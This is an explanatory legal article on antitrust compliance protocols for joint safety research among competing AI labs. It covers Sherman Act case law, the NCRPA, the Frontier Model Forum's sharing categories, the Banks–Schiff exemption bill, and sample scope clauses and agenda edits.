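# Antitrust compliance protocols for joint AI safety research: scope, agendas, attendance, minutes and exit

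## Why competing AI labs need rules for meeting

An antitrust compliance protocol is a set of written rules that competing companies adopt before they work together. It covers what participants may discuss, who may attend, what goes into the record and how a participant leaves. Antitrust law protects competition, and many dealings between rivals draw scrutiny under it. The protocol is meant to keep joint work from becoming an unlawful agreement and to provide evidence that the work stayed lawful.

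Trade associations have had rules for meetings for decades, since bringing competitors together is their ordinary business. The companies that develop frontier AI models, usually called labs, are now in a similar position. They compete for the same customers, but some also want to study together how their models could do serious harm. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists forms this could take. Labs could test each other's models, report accidents and near misses, or pool computing power. The most far-reaching option is an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. In one joint project in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead thinks the mere chance of an antitrust case may deter further projects even where the legal concern has little basis. Anthropic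 told a US agency in 2024 that regulators should issue guidance on what safety coordination current law permits.

### Section 1 and the element of agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, is the most important rule for competitors that cooperate. It outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade between the states or with other countries. A violation requires an agreement, so a lab that decides alone to delay a model or raise a price does not break this rule.

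Competitors can form an illegal agreement without signing anything. The Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, which Felstead quotes, defines the conspiracy in a criminal case as an understanding or "meeting of the minds" between competitors, and prosecutors need not prove that anyone carried out the plan. People who fix prices seldom write it down, so courts infer agreements from circumstances. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as addressees and demanded that they make later-run cinemas charge a minimum admission price. The distributors largely went along. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy among them without direct evidence that they had discussed it, because each knew that the others had received the same demand and that the plan depended on their joining in.

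Firms in a market with few sellers watch each other and often act alike, which does not by itself violate Section 1, according to Felstead, citing *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). A plaintiff must also show a "plus factor", such as conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, or private contact between the firms shortly before they acted alike. Canada's Competition Bureau draws a similar line in draft guidelines of July 2026. According to Mondaq's summary, *Competition Bureau Proposes New Cartel Enforcement Guidelines*, the Bureau will infer tacit agreements from a course of conduct but does not count parallel conduct by itself as an agreement.

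Suppose two labs postpone their next models in the same month, perhaps each for its own reasons. If their executives spent the previous week together with no agenda or minutes, a plaintiff could ask a jury to infer what they discussed, and the labs would have only their recollections to offer in response. A lawsuit can begin even without private contact. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes *Buist v. Anthropic*, in which consumers based their claim of an agreement on the companies' public statements.

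### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply Section 1 only to unreasonable restraints. Under the per se rule, some agreements are unlawful without any inquiry into their effects. Felstead's examples are agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. Under the rule of reason, which covers most US antitrust cases, a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition, considering the facts of the business and the history of the restraint. Courts also use a shortened version of the rule of reason, the "quick look", when anyone with a basic grasp of economics could see the harm.

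The choice of test often decides the case, because a defendant under the per se rule cannot defend the agreement by pointing to its benefits. That choice depends largely on whether the restraint stands alone. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* explains that a "naked" agreement on purchase prices, unconnected to any legitimate collaboration, is unlawful per se, while a restraint that forms part of a real joint project should be judged under the rule of reason. If two labs build safety tests together and agree to keep the questions secret, their secrecy agreement is ancillary to the project, because leaked questions would spoil the tests. If the same labs promised not to sell their safest models below a certain price, which is Felstead's example, the promise would probably count as price fixing even if both spent the extra revenue on safety research.

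The antitrust risk of a joint pause in development depends heavily on how labs structure it. Felstead examines four versions of a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other labs stop work on similar models.

| Version | What the labs do | Felstead's view of the risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
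| Pausing agreement | The labs sign a contract to pause when any of them has a model that fails | Considerable: it looks like a limit on output, which is ordinarily unlawful per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab contracts separately with one auditor and pauses when the auditor reports a failure anywhere | Real, though independent and objective tests give some argument for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | The labs pause because a law or regulation obliges them to | None |

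Under a mutual auditor, one lab's failed test stops another lab's work, even though the labs have no contracts with each other. An agreement made through a third party is still an agreement, and this matters whenever labs deal with each other through a joint body.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share civil enforcement of federal antitrust law, but only the Justice Department can prosecute crimes. State attorneys general can also sue, but most antitrust suits come from private businesses and individuals, who can recover three times their losses. A lab that has satisfied the federal agencies may therefore still have to defend itself in court.

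### When talk alone is the offense

Rivals can break Section 1 without promising each other anything about prices or releases. Competition depends partly on uncertainty, because a seller who does not know whether a rival is about to cut its price has to think about cutting first. In *United States v. Container Corp.* (1969), eighteen companies that made about 90% of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the southeastern United States told each other, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. They had not agreed to keep to any price, but the Supreme Court held the exchange unlawful because it tended to stabilize prices in a market that a few sellers dominated.

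The Court later made clear in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that such exchanges are not unlawful per se. It observed that they can also make markets more competitive, and that the main considerations are the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about salary data exchanged between oil companies, a federal appeals court treated current figures as riskier than old ones, specific figures as riskier than general ones, and private figures as riskier than published ones. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), two federal appeals courts recently ruled on pricing software within eleven months of each other, and both made liability depend on whether the program pooled competitors' non-public data.

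Lawyers call the dangerous material competitively sensitive information, meaning non-public facts that would help a rival predict or match a firm's conduct. Between AI labs, the clearest example is price, such as a planned cut in what business customers pay to use a model. Release dates are nearly as sensitive, because a lab that knows its rival's next model is five months away can take its time with its own. A lab that knows a rival's training budget can estimate the scale of the rival's next model and how much it must spend to keep up. Unreleased capabilities are also sensitive, because they are product features that customers have not yet seen.

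Safety researchers have good reason to ask about some of these facts. If a lab finds that a model still in training can break into computer systems, warning the other labs would help them check their own models. But they would also learn what the lab will soon be able to sell. Felstead considers it a shortfall that the 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic covered only public models, because tests before release would catch problems earlier. For antitrust purposes, the restriction was an advantage because it kept a great deal of sensitive information out of the exercise. Disclosures are also worth more to those who hear them in a market with few sellers, and Felstead cites a RAND study that found characteristics of a natural monopoly in the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that the labs build.

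### Why a safety motive is no defense by itself

Labs that cooperate on safety can truthfully say that they are not doing it to raise prices. The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society had 69,000 members, including about 12,000 consulting engineers, and its code of ethics barred members from competitive bidding. Clients had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before discussing the fee. The government sued in 1972. The Society admitted the essential facts but argued that bidding would tempt engineers to do cheap, inferior work, endangering the public.

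The trial court never examined whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that it didn't need to. Justice Stevens's opinion, which Justia publishes in full, explains that the rule of reason, despite its name, does not allow every reasonable argument for a restraint. Courts consider only whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Congress decides whether competition is good for the public in a particular trade, and it has made exceptions for farm cooperatives and insurance, among others. Stevens also pointed out that the Society's defense confirmed the charge, because the ban on bidding could protect the public only if it kept fees from falling. He declined to exempt dangerous goods as a class, because cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm and an exception that wide would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute."

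A pact among labs to slow their releases would conflict with this reasoning. Its defenders would say that competition makes labs hurry and that hurry makes them careless, much as the engineers argued about bidding. The opinion would still apply even if the stakes in AI are larger or the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, since the engineers also invoked danger to the public and Stevens did not rest his answer on the size of the danger. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, left a small opening. He thought the engineers' rule was far too broad under any standard, so he saw no need to decide whether the rule of reason, as applied to the professions, could ever take account of benefits other than competition.

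Antitrust specialists still treat *Professional Engineers* as an obstacle. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects a panel's unsigned answers on how the law should treat an agreement among AI firms to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. One panelist objected that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids courts from weighing competitive harm against safety benefits. Another recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

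Under the opinion, any lab may still hold back a model on its own judgment. Labs also have better arguments for joint safety research than for a joint slowdown. In a footnote, Stevens noted that courts had upheld marketing restraints related to a product's safety, provided that they had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to protecting the public or the seller. He also accepted that ethical norms can regulate and promote competition. Labs could argue along these lines that a shared test gives buyers a way to compare models, or that a joint project produces research that none of them would have paid for alone. The law recognizes both as benefits to competition. Courts applying the rule of reason also examine the reasons for a restraint, so good records of a safety purpose help to show that a project is genuine, but they will not justify an agreement that works by suppressing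 competition.

### The five parts of a protocol

Lawyers developed antitrust protocols for bodies in which rivals meet regularly. Trade associations had the most obvious need. The defendant in *Professional Engineers* was an association, and three years earlier, in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar*, the Court had condemned a minimum fee schedule that a county bar association published for its lawyers. Research consortia, whose members share facilities and results, adopted limits suited to technical work. Congress gave consortia that notify the government some protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The AI labs have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members already share some safety information under a voluntary agreement.

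A protocol for joint safety research has five parts:

- The scope statement is the written text that fixes what the project is for, what it covers and what it excludes, so that participants can tell when a conversation has strayed.
- Agenda review means that a lawyer checks the topics before each meeting and strikes the risky ones before anybody raises them.
- Minutes record what the participants discussed, which gives them an answer if someone later claims that they agreed on something else.
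- Attendance limits keep the people who decide on prices and releases away from rivals' sensitive information.
- The exit procedure gives a participant a recorded way to object, walk out or withdraw, so that it does not have to answer for what the others go on to do.

A protocol helps prevent improper conversations and leaves evidence in case of a lawsuit, but it does not give labs immunity from antitrust law. Older protocols had an easier task because the main worry was talk about prices, and an association can ban that topic and still do nearly everything its members came for. Labs that study dangerous capabilities cannot ban talk of capabilities. A safety method may also improve the product. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces one kind of risk and is something customers will pay for. Much of the difficulty in adapting the five parts of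 a protocol to AI comes from such dual-use safety topics, where the results also make models more capable or easier to sell.

### The gap in US guidance

Until late 2024, companies could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in April 2000, to see how the agencies judged cooperation between rivals. According to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*, the guidelines explained how the agencies weighed benefits against harm, used joint research and development as one of their examples, and contained "safety zones". The general zone covered collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market. A separate research zone applied where at least three independent research efforts outside the collaboration had the necessary assets.

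The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and did not replace them. According to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*, they said that the text did not reflect later decisions of the Supreme Court and the appeals courts, and that its methods of analysis had fallen behind developments in computer science, business strategy and economics. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented, and later, as chairman, he complained that the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark". The agencies now decide case by case on general principles, which, according to National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Launch Inquiry into Updating Antitrust Guidance for Business Collaborations* (2026), leaves businesses to work out their own analytical framework.

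On February 23, 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into new guidance, asking which topics and technologies needed it and giving algorithmic pricing and data sharing as examples. They later extended the comment deadline from April 24 to May 21, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026). In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still in progress, and the agencies appear to have issued no new guidelines since. In mid-November the Chamber's AI panelists were still asking for guidance. One wanted prompt answers for companies that request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Most of the panel opposed a formal exemption for AI safety.

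The labs lost an official method for analyzing joint research, but the guidelines had offered them limited protection. They described how two agencies intended to use their discretion and did not bind courts or private plaintiffs. The 20% zone would have been of little use to a project that included several of the largest developers, and nothing in the guidelines would have protected a bare agreement to slow down. Without an official method, a lab's lawyers have more reason to write their own limits, and to write them cautiously.

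### The talks of September 2026

The largest labs did not wait for new guidelines. On September 15, 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said at a Washington briefing that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver and cited airlines as an example of companies helping each other on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report. Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems. BusinessToday's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Anthropic had proposed a limited government waiver for safety coordination.

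The two companies may disagree less than this suggests. According to Asianet Newsable's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the talks appear to concern cooperation on safety, not a broader pact to slow or halt development. Amodei, according to Stan, said that coordinating on pace would need a waiver. Both could be right, because labs that compare test methods can expect to be judged under the rule of reason and have a good case, while labs that agree on how fast to release models are limiting output. But people who meet to discuss test methods can easily move on to the pace of releases, particularly when one of their chief executives has just publicly called for coordinating on it.

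Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Claims Journal reported that the proposal had gone into the annual defense bill, but that the odds of any AI measure passing before the end of the year were slim. Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The talks Lehane described therefore began under ordinary Section 1 law, and it is unclear from his reported remarks whether the three companies had written rules for them.

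## The written scope statement

The scope statement comes first in a protocol because the other four parts rely on it. Lawyers check each agenda item against it, and participants can cite it when they object to a conversation. In the United States, it can also affect the damages a lab owes if it loses an antitrust suit, because the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) limits damages only for conduct that the participants have described to the government.

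### What a scope statement contains

The statement opens with the project's purpose, in terms specific enough for an outsider to check the labs' conduct against. A judge could do this with "to compare ways of measuring whether released models help people attack computer systems", but "to advance AI safety" would fit almost anything. Courts more readily uphold a restriction that a real project needs, and they cannot tell what the project needs without knowing its purpose.

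Drafters can list the covered subjects by topic, such as cyber risk, or by the items participants exchange, such as test questions, scores and reports of failed safeguards. A list of items is easier to apply during a meeting. Almost any remark about a model has some bearing on cyber risk, but participants can easily see that a training budget is not on the list of items.

The statement should list excluded subjects separately from permitted ones because the same fact can fall under both. For example, a model's score on a hacking test is a test result, but if the lab has not released the model, the score is also information about a future product. The statement should specify that the exclusions take precedence where the lists overlap.

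The scope statement's duration terms cover how long participants may exchange information and how long they must keep it confidential. The confidentiality period should usually be longer, since a secret can keep its value after a project ends. An end date for the exchange makes the labs decide again whether to continue, so that a single project does not become a permanent channel between rivals.

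Researchers should not be able to amend the statement alone. They will often want a wider scope, usually for good scientific reasons, and may not notice the commercial value of what they add. Each lab's antitrust counsel can agree to changes in writing and date them, because a court may later need to know which version applied to a given conversation.

The last part of the statement covers subjects that nobody foresaw. It is safer to exclude an unlisted subject until counsel approve it. If participants could discuss anything not on the list, the list would restrict very little. A participant who wants to raise an unlisted subject should describe it to counsel in general terms, because a detailed request sent to everyone would itself disclose the information.

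### What the NCRPA protects

Congress passed the first version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) in 1984 for joint research, extended it to joint production in 1993 and added organizations that develop technical standards in 2004. The act defines a joint venture broadly, as "any group of activities" by two or more parties for purposes that include experimentation, the systematic study of phenomena, and the collection, exchange and analysis of research information. The parties do not have to form a company. Labs that run shared tests on their models and compare the results would probably qualify. An alert about a hacker is less likely to qualify, because it looks more like security work than research.

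A qualifying venture automatically gets two protections, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*. Courts must judge it under the rule of reason, even in cases under similar state laws, so a plaintiff cannot win by having the project declared unlawful per se. A venture that wins can also recover its legal fees if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith.

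The third protection limits damages, but only if the venture has notified the government. A successful plaintiff then recovers its actual losses, interest and legal costs, instead of the usual triple damages. If a court found that a joint project had cost business customers $100 million, the labs would owe that sum plus interest and legal costs, instead of $300 million plus legal costs. The limit also applies to damages claims by states and to claims under state antitrust law.

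The Act limits damages, but it doesn't stop anyone from suing or prevent a court from ordering the labs to end the project. The law firm Holland & Knight, writing about proposals to slow AI development, calls existing safe harbors of this kind "only partial protection".

### Notifying the government

One participant can file for the whole venture by sending a written notification to the Attorney General and the FTC at the same time, no later than 90 days after the parties sign a written agreement. For a research venture, the notification must identify the parties and describe the venture's nature and objectives. The Justice Department also asks for a draft of the public notice.

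Within 30 days, one of the agencies must publish a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. The notice names the parties and describes the planned activity in general terms. The damages limit takes effect on publication, or after 30 days if the agencies miss the deadline. The parties may withdraw the notification before publication, but then they lose the limit. Anything in the filing that the agencies do not publish stays confidential.

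AI organizations already use this procedure. The MLCommons Association, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, filed on May 16, 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2025). Publication does not mean approval and, unlike a business review letter, does not indicate the Department's intentions. Neither side in a lawsuit may cite the agencies' handling of the filing as evidence on the merits.

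The limit on damages applies only to a claim that "results from conduct that is within the scope of a notification". Suppose three labs file a notification for a project that tests whether released models can help with cyberattacks, and their researchers later start comparing the biology knowledge of unreleased models. A customer who sues over the biology comparisons can argue that the notification doesn't cover them and ask for triple damages. The scope statement and the notification should therefore match. The Department accepts additional documents with a filing, so the labs can attach the full scope statement and still keep it out of the public notice.

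The labs have to update the filing when the scope changes. To keep the damages limit, a venture must report a change in membership within 90 days under the Act, and the U.S. Department of Justice applies the same deadline to changes in a venture's nature or objectives. The labs have reason to file early because the limit applies only to claims brought after the notification takes effect.

### What the NCRPA leaves out

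The Act removes some kinds of conduct from its definition of a joint venture, so describing them in a notification does not help. They lose the guarantee of the rule of reason as well as the damages limit. The Act does not make them illegal, but ordinary antitrust law applies to them. The main exclusions are:

- exchanges of information about costs, sales, profitability, prices, marketing or distribution, unless the venture's purpose reasonably requires them;
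- agreements that restrict how a participant makes, markets or provides its own products and services;
- agreements that divide up a market;
- agreements that restrict or require a participant's other research and development, unless they are reasonably necessary to prevent misappropriation of the venture's results or of proprietary information that a participant contributed;
- other restrictions on a participant's activities that the venture's purpose does not reasonably require.

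The limit on other research matters for safety work. Two labs could agree that neither will train a model on the other's unpublished test questions, because the promise protects material that one of them contributed. The Act would not cover an agreement that neither will do any research on autonomous hacking, however good the reason, because it would restrict their outside research. An agreement to delay a model also falls outside the Act, because it restricts how a participant produces and provides its own product.

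Several exclusions depend on what the purpose "reasonably" requires, so the wording of the purpose clause affects what information the labs can justify sharing. If the stated purpose is to compare test scores, a lab will struggle to justify asking what a rival spends on computing. If the purpose is to find out how much a thorough safety test costs, the labs have a much better case for comparing their testing costs, though not their other budgets.

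### The Frontier Model Forum's three categories

The best-known scope for sharing safety information between AI labs comes from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members all signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about the risks of frontier AI. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working with members' experts and lawyers to define the scope and establish "necessary legal protections", which the announcement does not identify. It also held preliminary briefings on work that members had already published, including Anthropic's research on jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and OpenAI's threat reports. Starting with published work was cautious, because discussing it carries little antitrust risk.

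The agreement covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws can compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. The examples include jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model fail, and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in training data.
- Threats involve unauthorized access to a model or manipulation of it. Members can share information about possible attackers, their methods and the technical signs of an attack.
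- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The examples are abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyberattacks, and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act without human direction.

As a scope statement, the public description covers purpose and subjects well. The Forum calls the sharing "narrowly scoped" and ties it to major risks to national security and public safety. But the announcement lists no excluded subjects, sets no end date and gives no procedure for a subject that fits none of the categories. Its only mention of amendment is the Forum's aim to refine the arrangement over time. The full agreement may cover all of these points.

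The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page repeats the three categories and links to a progress update from February 2026 and an issue brief from May 2026. Neither the page nor the announcement reproduces the agreement, explains who decides whether an item belongs in a category, or gives the number of exchanges so far. An outsider can see what limits the Forum set but cannot judge from these descriptions how well those limits work.

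### Why capabilities of concern are the hardest to bound

Every lab wants to be rid of flaws and attackers, but a capability is often what the lab sells. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a criminal break into a hospital, and it can also help the hospital's security staff, who will pay for it. Customers also want models that carry out long tasks without supervision, which is close to what the Forum means by autonomy. The capability category therefore includes some of the most valuable facts about a future product.

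The boundary also depends on judgment. The Forum's definition requires the "potential to cause large-scale harm" but doesn't specify how advanced a capability must be to qualify. A lab that is unsure whether a result is serious may want to ask the others, but asking would disclose the result. The announcement's wording is inconsistent too. Its opening sentence refers to sharing information about "capability advances", which would cover any progress, while the category itself covers only capabilities of concern.

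A warning about a dangerous capability helps other labs most before release, when it also reveals most about a coming product. A warning about a jailbreak usually reveals much less about a lab's plans. A commentary on Mondaq accordingly treats discussions of vulnerabilities and malicious uses as close to ordinary cybersecurity sharing, and discussions of model capabilities, release timing and training investment as closer to exchanging competitively sensitive information.

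Drafters can narrow what labs share, but each restriction makes the research somewhat less useful. They can limit sharing to released models, but labs then lose early warning of dangers in unreleased ones. They can let a lab report only that a model has crossed an agreed danger threshold, without scores or dates, although rivals still learn that the lab has a powerful model. The least revealing option is to share the tests and keep the results private. Each lab then learns how to look for the danger in its own models, but not whether anyone else has found it.

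### Two scopes for cyber threats

The US government has already written scopes for information that rivals need to share to protect themselves. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint policy statement saying that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, according to Mondaq. They meant technical material such as defensive measures and threat signatures, which help a company recognize an attack. They did not give the same assurance about sharing prices, costs, output, customers or strategic plans.

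That scope works because the two kinds of information are easy to tell apart. A bank can send another bank the signature of a malicious program without revealing anything about its interest rates. The AI equivalent would be a report of a jailbreak or a stolen password. Capabilities and release dates are harder to classify, and the 2014 statement may not settle how the agencies would treat them. Like the withdrawn guidelines, the statement binds neither courts nor private plaintiffs, though Mondaq suggests that agency guidance can persuade judges.

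Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. Its protections include an antitrust exemption. The Act does not permit price fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists or plans for future competition.

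The 2015 Act was due to expire on September 30, 2025, but Congress has extended it through December 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, also reported the December deadline. The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations have urged congressional leaders to keep that provision. Labs that rely on the Act for cyber threat sharing should put its expiry date in their scope statement, so that counsel review the exchange if the law lapses.

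### The Banks–Schiff proposal

Senators Schiff and Banks have proposed an exemption that would do something similar for AI. They introduced it in a stand-alone bill on July 23, 2026, with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) describes the bill as tracking the 2015 Act and names the Frontier Model Forum among the bodies through which companies could share information. Google endorsed the bill. The release focuses mostly on distillation, in which a foreign developer copies a model by collecting its answers, but the bill covers much more.

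The text of the Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) defines its scope by the harm that AI could do. A covered risk exists if a model could:

- give a "covered nation", which in defense law means China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, a way to threaten national security by stealing, copying or developing it;
- substantially help someone build or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
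- seriously disrupt critical infrastructure;
- substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down;
- improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the other harms;
- be open to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits a covered nation.

The exemption has two branches. The first would let companies exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, in good faith and only to deal with that risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. The second would let them agree to delay or limit the release, training or testing of AI if they first send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction. The bill does not require approval or a waiting period. The second branch would allow the kind of agreement that the NCRPA excludes and that *Professional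 Engineers* makes hard to defend.

The first branch does not permit price fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The 2015 Act's list also includes customer lists and future competitive planning, but the bill's does not. A release date is a plan for future competition, so a lab that shared one would have to rely on the "exclusive purpose" requirement to show that the exchange was lawful.

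"Exclusive" allows no more than an "insubstantial part" to serve another purpose. The sponsors changed what that test applies to as they revised the text. The first version in the table is from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), offered by Latta, and the second is from the *Congressional Record* (2026).

| Version | What must be almost entirely for security | What the labs may do to slow development | Who receives notice |
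|---|---|---|---|
| House amendment, June 18 | The use of the information or assistance | Exchange information to coordinate strategies | Attorney General and FTC |
| Senate amendment, July 13 | The information or assistance | Exchange information to coordinate strategies | Attorney General |
| Stand-alone bill, July 23 | The "relevant action" | Coordinate or enter into agreements | Head of the Antitrust Division |

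The difference matters for dual-use safety topics. Suppose one lab sends another a technique that makes models follow safety instructions more reliably, and the second lab also uses it to improve a commercial assistant. Under the House wording, the labs could lose the exemption because of that later use. Under the July 23 bill, a court would look first at the act of sharing, but the receiving lab would still lose its protection if it did not use the information for a security purpose or lacked reasonable internal controls on other uses.

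Labs would still need a scope statement under the exemption. A lab claiming the exemption would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the exempted purpose. A dated statement of purpose, along with records showing that the labs kept to it, would be obvious evidence. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction by showing that an arrangement was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

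It is less clear how far the proposal got in the defense bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. The *Congressional Record* for July 13 shows that Schiff and Banks submitted their amendment and that the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", meaning it was held for possible later action but not adopted. The next day a vote to begin debate on the defense bill failed, 50–46, and MeriTalk reported in November that floor consideration had still not begun. Unless the underlying bill already contained similar language, the Senate had not adopted the exemption by then.

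The stand-alone Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, December 1, 2026) describes a continuing push to add stricter chip export controls to the year-end defense bill, so senators may still be able to add other AI provisions to it. If Congress does not pass the exemption in either bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again. Labs should therefore write their scope statements for existing law.

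### A sample clause and its trade-offs

Suppose three labs want to test whether their released models help people without specialist training break into computer systems. A short scope clause might read:

> The participants will compare methods for measuring whether publicly released AI models help people without specialist training break into computer systems. They may share test questions, test procedures, scores of released models on the shared tests, and descriptions of safeguards that failed during those tests. They will not share prices, costs, customer information, release dates, training budgets, training methods or information about unreleased models, even where the previous sentence would otherwise allow it. Each participant decides alone whether and when to train, release or limit any model, and remains free to do any other research. Sharing ends twelve months after signature,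 and participants will keep confidential information secret for three years after sharing ends. Antitrust counsel for every participant must approve any change in a dated document and, before the change takes effect, decide whether the government needs a new notification. A participant will send any subject not permitted above to its own counsel, without sharing the underlying information with another participant, and nobody will discuss it until counsel for every participant approve.

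Section 4 follows the NCRPA's exclusions because a promise to limit releases or other research would fall outside the Act. Section 7 makes the list in section 2 exhaustive. It also leaves a lawyer to decide how much to tell the other labs' counsel, who may need to know the general nature of a finding before they can approve discussing it.

The clause would let the labs find problems but would often keep them from working out the cause. If one model resists requests for hacking help much better than the others, the reason may be how its lab trained it, but section 3 excludes training methods. The same section also prevents a lab from warning the others about a dangerous result in an unreleased model.

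A broad clause allowing the labs to share "any information relevant to the safe development and deployment of frontier AI" would remove these obstacles, but it could also allow them to share every item on the excluded list. Release dates are relevant to safety because an early release leaves less time for testing. Training budgets are relevant because larger training runs may produce more dangerous models, and prices are relevant because cheap access makes misuse easier.

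The labs can start with the narrow clause and add specific items as the research requires them. For example, counsel could let a lab share how it removes instructions for writing malicious software from its training data, but not its other training methods. If the venture's objectives change, the labs must file a supplemental notification within 90 days. Adding items this way is too slow for an emergency, so the labs should also agree in advance on a faster route, such as a lawyer on call who can approve a limited warning the same day.

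## Agendas, counsel and minutes

The labs have to apply their scope statement at every meeting. Suppose three labs adopt the sample clause and meet monthly to compare test results. They propose topics before each meeting and produce minutes that may later be used as evidence. Lawyers mostly agree about how to run such meetings, but not about how strictly to keep to the agenda or how much the minutes should record.

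### Drafting the agenda

Researchers usually propose the agenda items, since they know which questions need answers, and one person collects them. At the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), the chair or secretary prepares the agenda, and ETSI's *Guidelines for Antitrust Compliance* (2021) require that participants receive it before the meeting. Rules for ETSI's industry groups, which appear in Law Insider's *Authorized deviations from the ETSI Technical Working Procedures*, also require at least 30 days' notice of a meeting. Early notice gives each company time to consult its own lawyer and object to a topic before anyone raises it.

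Advisers differ on which agendas lawyers need to see. The law firm Foley & Lardner lists advance approval of agendas among the usual precautions for trade associations, but adds that no precaution suits every setting. Murphy's *Fair Play* (2020) recommends legal review particularly when a meeting will cover sensitive topics, and Law360's *Trade Groups Face Antitrust Questions In Pandemic Response* offers similar advice. Selective review saves money for an association that mostly runs conferences and training. Almost all joint safety research is sensitive, so the labs' lawyers should see every agenda.

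The Truckload Carriers Association's *Guidelines for Conduct at Meetings* tell members to defer cooperative research, data collection and standard-setting until they can consult counsel. Trucking companies can easily do that because research is a sideline for them. Labs meeting about joint research would have nothing left to discuss, so their lawyers have to review the research before the meeting. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, discusses proposed programs with its lawyers before starting them, according to its *Antitrust Policy*. Labs need that early review as well as a check of each agenda, because lawyers approving a project can't foresee everything its researchers will later want to ask.

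For the invented meeting, counsel might edit the agenda like this:

| Researchers' proposal | Counsel's version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Latest cyber results | Scores of released models on the shared tests | "Latest" could include unreleased models |
| Why does Lab A's model refuse more often? | Safeguards that failed during the shared tests | The answer could reveal a training method |
| How long should labs test before a launch? | How long the shared tests take to run | The labs could end up agreeing on release dates |
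| Preview of Lab B's next model | Struck | The scope statement excludes it |
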